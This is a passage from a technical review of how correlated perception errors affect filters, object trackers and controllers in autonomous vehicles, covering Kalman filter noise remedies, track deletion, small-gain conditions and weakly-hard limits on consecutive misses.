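| White noise, variance 19 · R | 44 / 41 cm | 67 / 64 cm |
| Detector error added to the state | 40 / 40 cm | 60 / 60 cm |

For the parked van, the remedies improve the reported uncertainty but do not noticeably improve the estimate, because the measurements contain little information beyond their average. For the drifting distance, inflation also achieves most of the possible gain in accuracy.

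*Correcting Fixed Dimension Kalman Gain Vectors to Account for Colored Measurement Noise* (Fraser, 1967) proposed changing the filter's gains, without enlarging its state, to deal with a problem in the Apollo lunar module's autopilot. Fraser expected this to give worse estimates than including the noise in the state, but better ones than ignoring the correlation.

*TLIO* (2020) uses a neural network to estimate how far a person wearing a headset has moved in the past second. The network runs 20 times a second, so successive inputs share 95% of their data and the errors are correlated. Each estimate on its own was well calibrated, with more than 99% of errors within three predicted standard deviations, but *TLIO* still had to multiply the network's covariance by ten to account for the correlation. Giving the network a longer stretch of data made individual estimates more accurate but their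 errors more correlated, and the error over a whole walk stayed about the same.

Correlation between errors in different images limits what better calibration can achieve. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty of a network that locates runway corners, because overconfident values would make an aircraft's Kalman filter give too much weight to poor images. Calibrating each image separately does not remove any such correlation.

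Francesch Huc and D'Amico (2026), in *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter*, inflate the variance of the filter's estimate instead of the measurement variance. A spacecraft photographs an unfamiliar satellite every five seconds, a neural network estimates the change in position and orientation between images, and the filter combines these estimates with a model of the orbit. The network's errors are correlated, but the filter treats them as independent. To compensate, they multiply the variance of the relative orbit estimate by 1.006 at every step. In a filter that averages a constant, the variance would then never fall below that of an average of about 168 independent measurements.

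Removing this inflation in 200 simulated runs raised the median orbit error only slightly, from 2.3% to 2.9% of the distance to the satellite, but raised the 95th percentile from 7.4% to 33.8%. The squared error relative to the filter's covariance, which should average 6, rose from 20.6 to 78.7. Even with inflation, the errors were nearly twice as large as those implied by the filter's covariance.

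In one run, the orientation error jumped twice, both times when the network made errors of more than 5° in consecutive frames. These errors entered the filter's estimate and remained until other measurements corrected them. Images of one satellite with a dark coating were so underexposed that the filter converged in only 12% of that satellite's runs, and Francesch Huc and D'Amico excluded it from the figures above. Like the effect of a dark car on lidar, the coating's effect lasted for the whole encounter.

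An overconfident filter can also reject the measurements that would correct it. TLIO, for example, discards any measurement that is implausibly far from the prediction given its stated uncertainty. Francesch Huc and D'Amico use a loose threshold when the filter compares the current image with a much older one, because if the estimate has drifted in the meantime, a correct measurement will differ greatly from it.

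### When the filter can notice the problem

A filter's innovations, the differences z − x̂⁻ between measurements and predictions, show whether its noise model is right. If it is, they are uncorrelated over time. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) adjusts a model of coloured disturbances during operation until the innovations look white. These disturbances affect the motion, not the sensor, but correlated sensor errors also make the innovations correlated.

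The size of the innovations is a less reliable guide. For the parked van, their standard deviation is about 1 m, which matches the white-noise filter's prediction, and the correlation shows only in their order. *Tight Learned Event-Inertial Odometry (TLEIO)* (2026) inflates the covariance when the innovations are larger than predicted. This protects against sudden bad estimates from its network, but probably not against a moderate error that lasts.

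If the detector's error never changes, it can't be detected even from the order of the innovations. With φ = 1, the difference between two measurements of the parked van contains only fresh noise, because the distance and the bias both cancel. A detector that always adds 2 m to a distance of 20 m produces the same data as a correct detector at 22 m. If the van drives off, its speed can be estimated from the differences, but its position remains uncertain by the same 2 m.

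Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* for an aircraft that estimates its position from the corners of a runway in a single image. If the errors in the corners match the shift that a sideways movement of the aircraft would cause, the estimate moves sideways and the corners still fit it perfectly. Without further assumptions, the position error therefore has no finite limit. They obtain a limit by considering only specific faults, such as an error in one corner.

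Separating a constant bias from the state therefore requires a second source of information, such as another sensor. Motro and Ghosh combined a camera detector, which estimated distance poorly, with a few lidar beams. Their tracker stored a persistent distance bias for each vehicle and could compare the camera's estimates with the lidar measurements.

A known movement can serve the same purpose. A single camera can't distinguish a small satellite nearby from a large one further away. Francesch Huc and D'Amico mount the camera off-centre and let the spacecraft roll, so the camera moves by a known distance and the satellite's apparent shift shows how far away it is. The median orbit error was 2.3% with the roll and 30.6% without it.

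Tests of another spacecraft system show what a lasting bias might look like. *DOPER* (2026) presents a neural network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from single images. In one sequence of 2,371 images, a Kalman filter reduced the average orientation error from 7.2° to under 1°, but the position error only from 17.8 to 12.9 cm. A smoother, which also uses later images, reduced the orientation error to 0.6° but left the position error at 12.9 cm. Averaging over so many images reduced the position error relatively little, which suggests a lasting offset.

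### A "detectable" flag for missed objects

Most trackers for road traffic use a filter to estimate each object's position, and rules or probabilities to assess whether the object exists. Motro and Ghosh regard missed and false objects as more serious than position errors, so they treat position errors as white noise, although they do not consider this realistic.

In one of their examples, a lidar detector loses a distant black car for three frames. Before the gap, the tracker gives the car a 0.999 probability of existing. If the detector misses 5% of real objects, independently in each frame, Bayes' rule gives the probability *r* after one more miss:

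```
r_new = 0.05 · r / (0.05 · r + 1 − r)
```

The probability falls to 0.98, then 0.71, then 0.11. After three misses, the tracker treats a car it had followed for some time as probably not there.

Motro and Ghosh give each tracked object a hidden flag, "detectable" or "not detectable", that switches according to a Markov chain. The detector can't find an object while it is "not detectable". This applies the two-state error model separately to each object. In their example, objects are detectable 95% of the time, and the effect of the last observation halves with every frame.

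Suppose the detector always finds a detectable object. After a detection, the probability of a miss in the next frame is then 2.5%. After a miss, it is 52.5%, because the object is probably still undetectable. The probability of three misses in a row after a detection is 0.025 × 0.525², or 0.7%, compared with 0.0125% for independent misses. The car's existence probability therefore falls only to about 0.87 (Motro and Ghosh give 0.875).

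| Misses in a row | Existence probability, independent misses | Existence probability, with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.00002 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.00000004 | 0.22 |

The flag makes a first miss slightly stronger evidence against the object, because a detector that has just found an object will usually find it again. The flag also helps the tracker match the car to its existing track when the car reappears. With an existence probability of 0.11, the tracker could easily assign the new detection to a new vehicle and lose its estimate of the car's speed.

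### False objects that stay in place

Independence causes the opposite mistake with false detections. In another of Motro and Ghosh's examples, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles beside the road together look like a vehicle to the detector. Its confidence is only 0.15 in each frame. But if false detections are independent, they should rarely recur in the same place, and Motro and Ghosh put the relative probability of a repetition at 0.01. After four detections, the probability that the vehicle is real is

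```
0.15⁴ / (0.15⁴ + 0.01³) = 0.998
```

Four doubtful detections have become near-certainty, although all four have the same cause.

Motro and Ghosh therefore track false objects as well, and give every object a probability of being genuine. Repeated detection alone is then weak evidence that an object is real. The tracker relies instead on the assumption that false objects rarely move and rarely persist when the viewing angle changes. When the detector reported a real car with low confidence, the tracker soon estimated that it was moving at more than 6 m/s and raised its probability of being genuine. Neither test would do much to raise that probability for a stopped car straight ahead, since it doesn't move and the viewing angle hardly changes.

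They tested both changes on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles. The scores below are MOTA, which is 100 minus misses, false objects and confusions between objects, each as a percentage of the number of annotated objects.

| Detector | Full tracker | Without the flag | Without tracking false objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, a strong lidar network | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones, a lightweight lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
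| MonoGRNet, a camera network, plus six lidar beams | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Tracking false objects raised the tracker's score by 5 to 14 points. Without it, the tracker did worse with camera and lidar together than with the camera alone, which scored 42.6, because it matched lidar returns from other things to vehicles the camera had detected.

The "detectable" flag added only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and with ten scenes, differences this small could be due to chance. Motro and Ghosh suggest that few unexpected misses remained for PointRCNN because their tracker already calculates from the lidar data which vehicles are hidden. The score is also a poor measure of the flag's usefulness because it weights every frame equally, so a long run of misses in front of the car counts the same as an equal number of scattered misses at the roadside.

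For comparison, the rule-based tracker AB3DMOT scored 82.5 with PointRCNN's detections, below the full tracker but above the version that doesn't track false objects.

### When to delete a track

Every tracker must eventually delete objects that it no longer detects. If it does so when their existence probability falls below 50%, it would delete the black car at the third miss under independence and at the sixth with the flag. A more cautious threshold of 1% would delay deletion by one miss under independence, to the fourth, and by eight with the flag, to the fourteenth.

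Many trackers delete an object after a fixed number of misses, such as nine in the stopped-car case. Suppose an engineer wants no more than 1% of bursts of misses to cause a deletion. If misses are independent and occur in 10% of frames, a limit of three is enough, because the probability that a miss is followed by two more is 0.1², or 1%. With a persistence of 0.8, that probability is 0.8², so the same limit would delete the object in 64% of bursts, and the engineer would have to raise the limit to 22.

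With the higher limit, the tracker also keeps objects that have left, or never existed, for 22 frames after their last detection. At ten frames a second, that is 2.2 seconds instead of 0.3, long enough for a car to brake hard unnecessarily. The flag has the same side effect. If the detector reports a phantom for several seconds and then stops, the tracker may treat it as a real object that has become temporarily undetectable.

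A tracker can also keep a track while its estimate of the object's position becomes increasingly wrong. During a gap in detections, it has to predict the position, usually by assuming a constant speed. If the car ahead starts to brake at 5 m/s² when the gap begins, the predicted position is 22 cm too far ahead after 0.3 seconds and 12 m too far ahead after 2.2 seconds. A controller that relied on this prediction could brake too late and hit the car.

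Deleting tracks quickly, on the other hand, lengthens short gaps. Suppose a tracker deletes an object after one miss and reports it again at the third detection in a row:

```
detector   . . . X . . X . . X . . . .
tracker    . . . X X X X X X X X X . .
```

The tracker has turned three isolated misses into a gap of nine frames, and eight are enough to cause a crash in the braking example. If the detector misses 30% of frames independently, its runs of misses average 1.4 frames. After this tracker, the object is missing from 66% of frames, in gaps that average 6.4 frames. The tracker's errors are strongly correlated over time even though the detector's are independent, so an analysis that assumes independent errors at the tracker's output is wrong whichever detector is used.

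## How the controller steers into or away from poor perception

The controller affects how well a vehicle perceives because it changes the vehicle's position, and perception accuracy depends on position. Suppose a car keeps its lane using a camera and a neural network trained mostly on images taken near the lane's centre. A wrong estimate makes the car steer off centre, where the lane markings appear at angles that are rarer in the training images. The next estimate is then worse, and the car may move further off.

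### A loop in which errors grow

Let x_t be the car's offset from the lane centre at frame *t*, and e_t the error in the estimated offset. In each frame, the controller removes 30% of the offset it has been given:

```
x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.3 · (x_t + e_t) = 0.7 · x_t − 0.3 · e_t
```

Suppose that the error is at most ε at the centre, and that this limit rises by *L* for each metre off centre, so |e_t| ≤ ε + L · |x_t|. Then

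```
|x_{t+1}| ≤ (0.7 + 0.3 · L) · |x_t| + 0.3 · ε
```

For L = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 0.85, and the offset settles within 0.3ε / 0.15 = 2ε. If ε is 10 cm, the car stays within 20 cm of the centre, compared with 10 cm if the error did not grow with the offset. For L = 0.9 with the same ε, the limit is 1 m. For L = 1.2, the factor is 1.06, so the limit on the offset grows by at least 6% per frame and the calculation no longer gives a finite bound.

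For a loop x_{t+1} = a · x_t − b · e_t, with *a* between 0 and 1 and *b* positive, the same steps give

```
condition          L · b / (1 − a) < 1
long-run limit     |x| ≤ b · ε / (1 − a − b · L)
```

The fraction b / (1 − a) is the largest offset that errors of up to 1 m can cause, and *L* is the extra error that an offset of 1 m can cause. The product of the two must stay below 1, which control engineers call a small-gain condition. In the lane example, the fraction is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so *L* must be below 1. At *L* = 1, the error can be as large as the offset, and a car 1 m off centre may appear centred.

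Gentler steering slows the drift here but doesn't reduce how far the car drifts. If the controller removes only 3% of the estimated offset per frame, *b* is 0.03 and *a* is 0.97, so the fraction is still 1.

A car with L = 1.2 will not necessarily leave its lane. Suppose ε is negligible and the error is always as large as the limit allows. An error that hides the offset lets it grow by 6% in one frame. An error that exaggerates the offset makes the car steer back harder, which cuts the offset to 34% of its previous size. If the two kinds of error are equally likely and independent in each frame, the expected squared offset falls by 38% per frame. The expected squared offset grows only if the probability that an error is followed by another of the same kind is above about 89%. In this example, the strong dependence on position is therefore dangerous only because the errors also persist.

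### Staying close to the training data

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) turn the small-gain condition into a design rule for controllers that use camera images. They assume that the vehicle's dynamics are linear and known, and that the image depends only on the vehicle's state. The perception error is at most R₀ at the training points, and within a radius *r* of each point it changes by at most *S* per unit of distance. To estimate *S*, they sample densely around the training points, take the steepest change in error, and add a margin for the gaps between samples. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

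Two inequalities then limit each other:

```
error     ≤ R₀ + S · distance
distance  ≤ d + G · error
```

Here "error" and "distance" are the largest perception error and the largest distance from the training data during a run. The planned path would stay within *d* of the data if perception were perfect, and *G* measures how strongly errors move the vehicle. Substituting the second line into the first gives

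```
error ≤ (R₀ + S · d) / (1 − S · G)
```

provided that S · G is below 1 and the vehicle stays within the radius *r*. (The printed theorem omits the *S* in front of *d*, but its proof leads to this formula.) In the lane example, R₀ is ε, *S* is *L*, *G* is 1 and *d* is 0. With ε = 10 cm and L = 0.5, the error is at most 20 cm, as long as the slope of 0.5 holds at least 20 cm from the training data.

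An engineer can impose the limit on *G* while optimising the controller, but a controller that reacts less to perception errors generally follows its waypoints less closely. Dean and colleagues also prove that the limit cannot be relaxed in general, because for some systems an error function with slope *S* makes the loop unstable whenever *G* is 1/S or more. In the lane example, this error function makes the car appear centred wherever it is.

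The proof uses only the largest error, so it holds for errors in any order, including persistent ones. It covers a change in the weather, which alters the image without moving the car, only if R₀ and *S* are large enough for the new conditions too.

Dean and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated vehicle that had to follow a fixed path. In one test, the images showed a blurry white circle on a black background, and in the others, they came from a dashboard camera in CARLA. The perception programs were a linear map, a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and a version of ORB-SLAM, which compares each image with a database of about 200 stored images. All three made larger errors further from their training data.

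Across 200 runs, the controllers designed with the limit on *G* stayed close to the data. Standard controllers that ignored the link between position and error drifted away from it, and perception then failed. The vehicle was a point whose acceleration the controller set directly, so the tests are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular error limit for a real car.

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) let the error limit vary with the state and optimise the path together with the controller, so the vehicle can detour through places where it perceives well. They compare this with a method that plans as if perception were perfect, and with one that seeks good views but leaves no safety margin for the remaining error. The table shows how often each method violated a safety constraint in 750 simulated runs per task.

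| Task | Joint optimisation | Perfect perception assumed | Good views, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot with light and dark areas | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car with overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid with partial sensing | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Joint optimisation was safer than assuming perfect perception in two tasks and made no difference in the other two. Seeking good views without a margin was the worst choice in all four tasks. The car's 1.6% is above zero presumably because some errors exceeded the limit, which Leeman and colleagues fitted to data with a method that allows outliers. They say the limit is most reliable near its calibration data.

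### Why error rates change with the controller

A network's overall miss rate is an average over the states that the vehicle visits:

```
miss rate = Σ_s (share of frames in state s) · P(miss | s)
```

Only the second factor is a property of the network. Suppose the network misses the lane markings in 5% of frames within half a metre of the centre and in 40% of frames further out. Its overall miss rate is 5.7% with a controller that keeps the car within half a metre of the centre 98% of the time, and 12% with one that cuts corners and keeps it there only 80% of the time.

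Measuring a separate rate for each state avoids this problem, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also computes a separate error bound for each region of the state space. But a new controller may visit states with no data. Frames in the same bin can also differ between controllers. In the CARLA study by Cleaveland and colleagues, the data were collected at a constant 6 m/s, while the braking tests started at 20 m/s. Both included the same distances, but hard braking tilts a car and its camera downward.

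Speed also affects persistence. At ten frames a second, a 12 m shadow lasts 20 frames at 6 m/s and six frames at 20 m/s. If every frame in the shadow is a miss, persistence is 95% in the slow recording and 83% in the fast one. If the car reacts by braking in the shadow, it stays there longer and the burst of misses lengthens.

Miao and colleagues tried to correct perception errors during the drive, and their success depended heavily on the controller. Their program learns which true states could have produced a given estimate, then passes the riskiest to the controller. It learned this from 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, recorded with a safe controller in 20 kinds of weather. They tested it in CARLA with three steering controllers, three roads and five levels of fog and rain. The car had to follow another vehicle without hitting it or leaving the lane. Without the correction, all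 45 runs ended unsafely, although the same controllers were safe with perfect perception.

| Steering controller | Runs made safe, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 6 |
| Stanley | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 |

The perception networks, roads and weather were the same for each controller. In all 12 failures, the true state at some point fell outside the set that the program considered possible. The difference may be because the controllers steered the car into states that were rare in the recorded data, though some controllers may also cope better with the same errors.

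Dean and colleagues warn that any statistical guarantee has to account for this shift in the data when one controller replaces another. Several recent papers try to do so:

- *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) updates a controller repeatedly. An error threshold calibrated with one version is not directly valid for the next, so the method adds an offset that depends on how much the two versions can differ in their effects.
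- *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) studies what happens when a neural network replaces the controller that collected its training data. If the original loop is stable, the shift in visited states is approximately bounded, but it grows as the loop becomes slower to correct deviations. For one variable, it is proportional to 1 / (1 − a), which is 3.3 in the lane example and 20 for a loop with a = 0.95.
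- *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with the reactions of other road users. Adding a safety margin changes how a car drives, other drivers respond, and the data used to choose the margin become outdated. The method looks for a margin that remains valid after they have responded.

Tests outside the loop can rank controllers in the wrong order. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) examined robot controllers that had learned from demonstrations, some with noise added during training. When given recorded situations with a lasting error in the position readings, several controllers responded only weakly to the error and so looked robust. In closed loop, none of them stayed robust, and the controller that had looked most robust was the most fragile.

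The lane example suggests why. With a constant error *e*, the loop settles at an offset of −e for any correction rate *b*. If *e* is 10 mm, a controller with b = 0.3 moves 3 mm in the first step and one with b = 0.03 moves 0.3 mm, so the second takes longer to drift, but both end up 10 mm off.

### Training perception where errors matter

A perception network usually learns to make its average error small, although the same error can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* calculates a risk ρ(s, e) for each state *s* and error *e*. This is the expected future cost if the network makes that error once and then continues to make errors according to an assumed model. A more cautious version averages only the worst outcomes. The risk enters the training in two ways:

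```
training loss        usual loss + λ · ρ(s, e)
sampling weight      w(s) = max_e ρ(s, e) − ρ(s, 0)
```

The first formula steers the network towards less harmful errors, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The second produces more training images for states where an error makes a large difference. States where a crash is unavoidable get a low weight, because accurate perception can no longer prevent the crash.

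Balancing a pendulum shows that the direction of an error matters. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push it back. An estimate of zero is off by the same amount, but it makes the controller do nothing, and the pendulum may fall. With the changed loss, the average time before the pendulum fell rose from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500.

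The main test used a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can climb or descend in time to avoid them. It simulated 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near-collision without evasive action. Choosing training images by risk reduced near-collisions by 33%. Also changing the loss brought the reduction to 37%, but changing the loss alone helped only slightly.

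On images sampled evenly from the whole field of view, the detector found 39% of aircraft, compared with 38% before, so a conventional test would have shown almost no improvement. The gain came largely from detecting aircraft when just enough time remained to avoid them.

The risk calculation uses an error model that depends only on the current state, so it treats a miss as one lost frame followed by ordinary performance. It therefore underestimates the danger of a miss that is likely to continue. The measured reduction in near-collisions does not rely on that assumption, because the simulations ran the real network on a new image at each step. If the risk calculation accounted for persistent errors, training might put more weight on earlier frames, when there is still time for a run of misses to end.

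*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) adjusts perception and control together. Its program estimates a set of possible true states for each perceived state and searches for a controller that is safe for the whole set. If the search fails, the program collects more perception data where they are most useful and tries again. More data cannot help if the network cannot distinguish two very different states, such as a car at the left edge of the lane and one at the right edge. The program then lists the perceived states that prevent a safe controller, so engineers can see where to improve the network.

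### Predicting and avoiding poor perception

A vehicle can avoid places where it perceives badly only if it can recognise them in advance. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, train a second model to predict the perception system's errors from raw sensor data. Earlier failure predictors needed people to label examples, but they label theirs automatically by checking whether results from different sensors and different times agree. On real robots, the predictions reduced errors in estimated position. The labels would miss a bias that affects all the compared results equally.

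*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) describes a planner that avoids unfamiliar parts of the image. The program hides one region at a time and uses a network to fill it in. If the result is far from the original, the region probably shows something absent from the training images. The planner scores each possible path by the least familiar region it crosses and discards paths that score below a threshold. If none are left, the vehicle backs up and turns.

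In a simulated lunar landscape with astronauts and equipment that were absent from the network's training data, this greatly reduced collisions. With a single score for the whole image, the vehicle can only stop and turn away, whereas a map lets it drive around the unfamiliar object. However, perception can be poor even in familiar conditions. If a network was trained on many images with low sun, glare may score as familiar even though the network still cannot detect a car in it.

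Some planners predict the quality of perception along each possible route. *GFM-Planner* (2025) chooses paths on which a robot's lidar will find enough distinctive shapes to determine its position. In real-world tests, the robot located itself more accurately on these paths than on those from competing planners, but the method needs a map made in advance and assumes that nothing in it moves. *Look as You Leap* (2025), a planner for robots with many joints, predicts perception quality with a small network instead of running the full perception software for every pose. This makes planning about ten times faster with similar detection accuracy. *Look as You Leap* proposes adding light and occlusion to the predictions in future work.

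Another option is to give the vehicle a backup controller that can keep it in a region where the error in its estimated state is known to be small, as in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Such designs are not yet standard. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that many learned planners still take the output of perception as given, and lists closer coupling between perception and planning as a subject for future research.

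### What caution costs

The correction by Miao and colleagues slowed the car only slightly. In the 33 runs that it made safe, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In clear weather, where the car was safe without it, the correction still added 2.6%. A car that drives mostly in clear weather would therefore lose most of this time when the correction has no benefit.

Slowing down is the simplest form of caution. In the braking example, a car at 15 m/s instead of 20 needs 14 m to stop and covers 1.5 m between frames, so the detector would have to miss 18 frames in a row, instead of eight, to cause a crash. The table shows the effect of slowing down only in glare, for the glare detector from the earlier sections.

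| Speed in glare | Misses needed for a crash | Crash probability per approach | Extra travel time overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 8 | 4.7% | 0% |
| 15 m/s | 18 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 10 m/s | 34 | 0.4% | 10% |

An analysis that assumed independent misses would exaggerate the benefit of slowing down, just as it would exaggerate the benefit of a faster camera. Slowing to 15 m/s would appear to reduce the crash probability by a factor of ten billion instead of 2.6. Slowing down also would not reduce the chance of hitting an obstacle that the detector misses in every frame.

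The table is for a car that always recognises glare, but NHTSA found that Tesla's system often failed to do so until just before a crash. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose perception is poor on 1% of road sections, and a predictor flags 90% of these but also 5% of the good ones. About 85% of its warnings are then false, so most of the resulting detours or slowdowns are unnecessary. A higher warning threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the predictor would miss more of the poor sections.

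A detour makes sense only if the risk it avoids is greater than the risk on the extra distance. It does not help with a dirty lens, which affects the car on every route. If a car avoids glare, its recordings will contain little of it. The measured miss rate will then fall even though the detector has not improved, and engineers will have little data on how the detector performs when glare is unavoidable.

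## Limits on consecutive misses

Every crash probability so far has depended on an estimate of how misses cluster. An engineer can instead set a limit on consecutive misses, such as seven, and prove that the vehicle is safe for every sequence of hits and misses within that limit. The proof doesn't require a miss rate, a persistence value or an independence assumption.

### Limits on missed deadlines

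The idea comes from real-time computing, where a control program normally has to finish each calculation before the next one is due. Bernat, Burns and Liamosi (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, observed that most systems with strict deadlines could miss some of them, provided this happens in a known and predictable way. They defined four limits on missed deadlines, now known as weakly-hard constraints. Applied to frames, they are:

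```
at most m misses in any K frames, in any order
at least h hits in any K frames, in any order
at most N misses in a row
at least h hits in a row somewhere in any K frames
```

The first two lines express the same limit if h = K − m. For example, allowing at most two misses in any ten consecutive frames is the same as requiring at least eight hits.

One limit implies another if every sequence that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A limit of two misses in any ten frames implies at most two misses in a row. The reverse is false, because a detector that misses every second frame never misses two in a row but misses five in ten. The two-in-ten limit also guarantees three hits in a row somewhere in any ten frames, since two misses divide the eight hits into at most three groups. A tracker that reports an object only after three consecutive hits needs this guarantee, because it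 would never report an object that the detector misses every second frame.

For limits with different windows, Moyano, Hammadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes*, give an exact test from the paper by Bernat and colleagues. Rewritten for misses, it means that a limit of *m* in *K* allows at most

```
⌊q/K⌋ · m + min(m, q mod K)
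```

misses in any *q* frames, where ⌊q/K⌋ is the number of complete windows and q mod K is the number of frames left over. Two in ten therefore allows at most 12 misses in 55 frames, and three in ten allows 18. In their stopped-car study, Salay and colleagues counted any 14 misses in 55 frames as a crash, so two in ten would rule out a crash by that definition and three in ten would not.

### How strict the limit has to be

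In the braking example, a crash requires eight consecutive misses, starting when the obstacle comes into range, so a limit of seven is safe.

A limit of two misses in ten frames is also safe, because the first hit comes by the third frame and the car stops with at least 11 m to spare, but it is much stricter than necessary. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten frames, 1,016 contain no run of eight misses, but only 56 contain at most two misses. The limit would needlessly rule out a detector that misses 10% of frames independently, since that detector exceeds two misses in 7% of ten-frame windows but has only a one in 100 million chance of missing the first eight frames.

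These limits are for a car that keeps braking after the first detection. If the car instead brakes only in frames in which it detects the obstacle, as in the CARLA study by Cleaveland and colleagues, it needs 25 braking frames to stop, and every miss before it stops adds to the stopping distance. If every second frame is a miss, the car needs 51 m and crashes, although it never misses two frames in a row. A limit on consecutive misses therefore can't prevent a crash here unless it forbids all misses, but a limit on misses within a window can. The table gives the longest stopping distance under each limit, which occurs when the misses come as early as possible, while the car is still moving fast.

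| Limit | Longest stopping distance |
|---|---|
| No misses | 25.0 m |
| Two in ten | 33.3 m |
| Three in ten | 38.9 m |
| Four in ten | 45.8 m |

With 40 m available, this car can tolerate three misses in ten.

### An automaton of allowed sequences

To check every allowed sequence, a program needs a compact description of them. The usual choice is an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows, in which each arrow stands for a hit or a miss. For at most one miss in any three frames, it has three states:

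```
        hit
       ┌───┐
       ▼   │
  ┌──► A ──┘        A   no miss in the last two frames
  │    │ miss       B   a miss in the last frame
  │    ▼            C   a miss in the frame before last
  │    B
  │    │ hit
  │    ▼
  └─── C
   hit
```

Only state A has an arrow for a miss. After a miss, the sequence must pass through B and C, with a hit in each, before another miss is possible. The paths through the diagram are exactly the allowed sequences.

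An automaton that allows at most *N* misses in a row only has to count up to *N*, so a limit of seven needs eight states. A limit of *m* misses in any *K* consecutive frames needs as many states as there are ways to choose *m* frames from *K*, which is 45 for 2 misses in 10 frames and 184,756 for 10 in 20.

### Proving that every allowed sequence is safe

A program can combine the automaton with a model of the vehicle, as in the product chain for glare, except that transitions are either allowed or forbidden instead of having probabilities. If no path leads to an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for every allowed sequence.

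For a controller that runs indefinitely, engineers also want to know whether deviations die out. In the earlier trailer example, the squared angle halved after a hit and grew by half after a miss. At a limit of *m* in *K*, it changes over *K* frames by a factor of at most

```
0.5^(K−m) · 1.5^m
```

If at most six of every ten steps are misses, each block of ten steps multiplies the squared angle by at most about 0.71, so the angle decays to zero. If seven are misses, the factor can be about 2.1, and the angle can grow. Allowing at most two misses in a row does not guarantee decay, because the sequence miss, miss, hit multiplies the squared angle by 1.125 each time it repeats.

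Under the limit of six misses in ten, the angle can reach at most 3.4 times its starting value, which happens after six misses at the start. This trailer jackknifes at four times the starting angle, so it would never jackknife under this limit, although it sometimes did when misses followed a Markov chain.

When a system has several variables, each hit or miss multiplies them by a matrix, and the order of hits and misses affects the result. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) calculates bounds on the joint spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor per step that any allowed sequence can produce. The system is stable if this radius is below 1. The method stores a separate copy of the system's variables for each state of the automaton and multiplies by zero whenever a sequence breaks the limit, so forbidden sequences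 don't affect the radius.

One test used an industrial process whose controller could miss deadlines. After a miss, the computer either abandoned the calculation or finished it late, and meanwhile the control input was either set to zero or left unchanged. Under all four combinations, the process was stable with at most one miss in any three consecutive deadlines. It is therefore also stable under the stricter limit of one miss in any longer window. For limits of two misses in three and two in four, the lower bound on growth was below 1 and the upper bound was above 1, so the calculation did not show whether the process was stable.

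**Lyapunov functions.** For nonlinear systems, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a positive measure of the deviation that falls at every step. A gap in measurements can make any such function rise for a while. Hertneck, Linsenmayer and Allgöwer (2020), in *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems*, allow this, as long as the function falls over every allowed sequence of a chosen length. They first bound how fast it can change during each possible gap between inputs that arrive. In their example, at most three of any 20 inputs can be lost, and the controller holds its last input in the meantime:

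| Gap between inputs that arrive | Bound on the function's growth rate, per second |
|---|---|
| 1 sampling period | −1.5 |
| 2 sampling periods | −0.5 |
| 3 sampling periods | +2 |
| 4 sampling periods | +4 |

With a sampling period of 0.195 seconds, three losses in a row can increase the function by a factor of up to 23. If the next 16 inputs all arrive, the function falls by a factor of at least 108, to no more than 21% of its value before the losses. A program checks the other allowed sequences in the same way.

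When Hertneck and colleagues assumed only that no more than three inputs are lost in a row, they could prove stability only for sampling periods below 0.125 seconds. The window of 20 allowed a 56% longer period. For a perception system, a longer period might make a slower camera or a larger network acceptable.

**Reachability.** Stability alone doesn't show that a vehicle stays within its lane. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *SAW*, present a tool that looks for starting states from which a nonlinear system never leaves a given safe region. It works in four steps:

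1. Divide the safe region into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate which cells the system can reach in one sampling period after a hit and after a miss. A miss means that the control input is zero.
3. Follow these connections for *K* periods with at most *m* misses, and discard every cell from which the system could leave the safe region.
4. Discard every cell from which the system could be in a discarded cell after *K* periods, and repeat until nothing changes.

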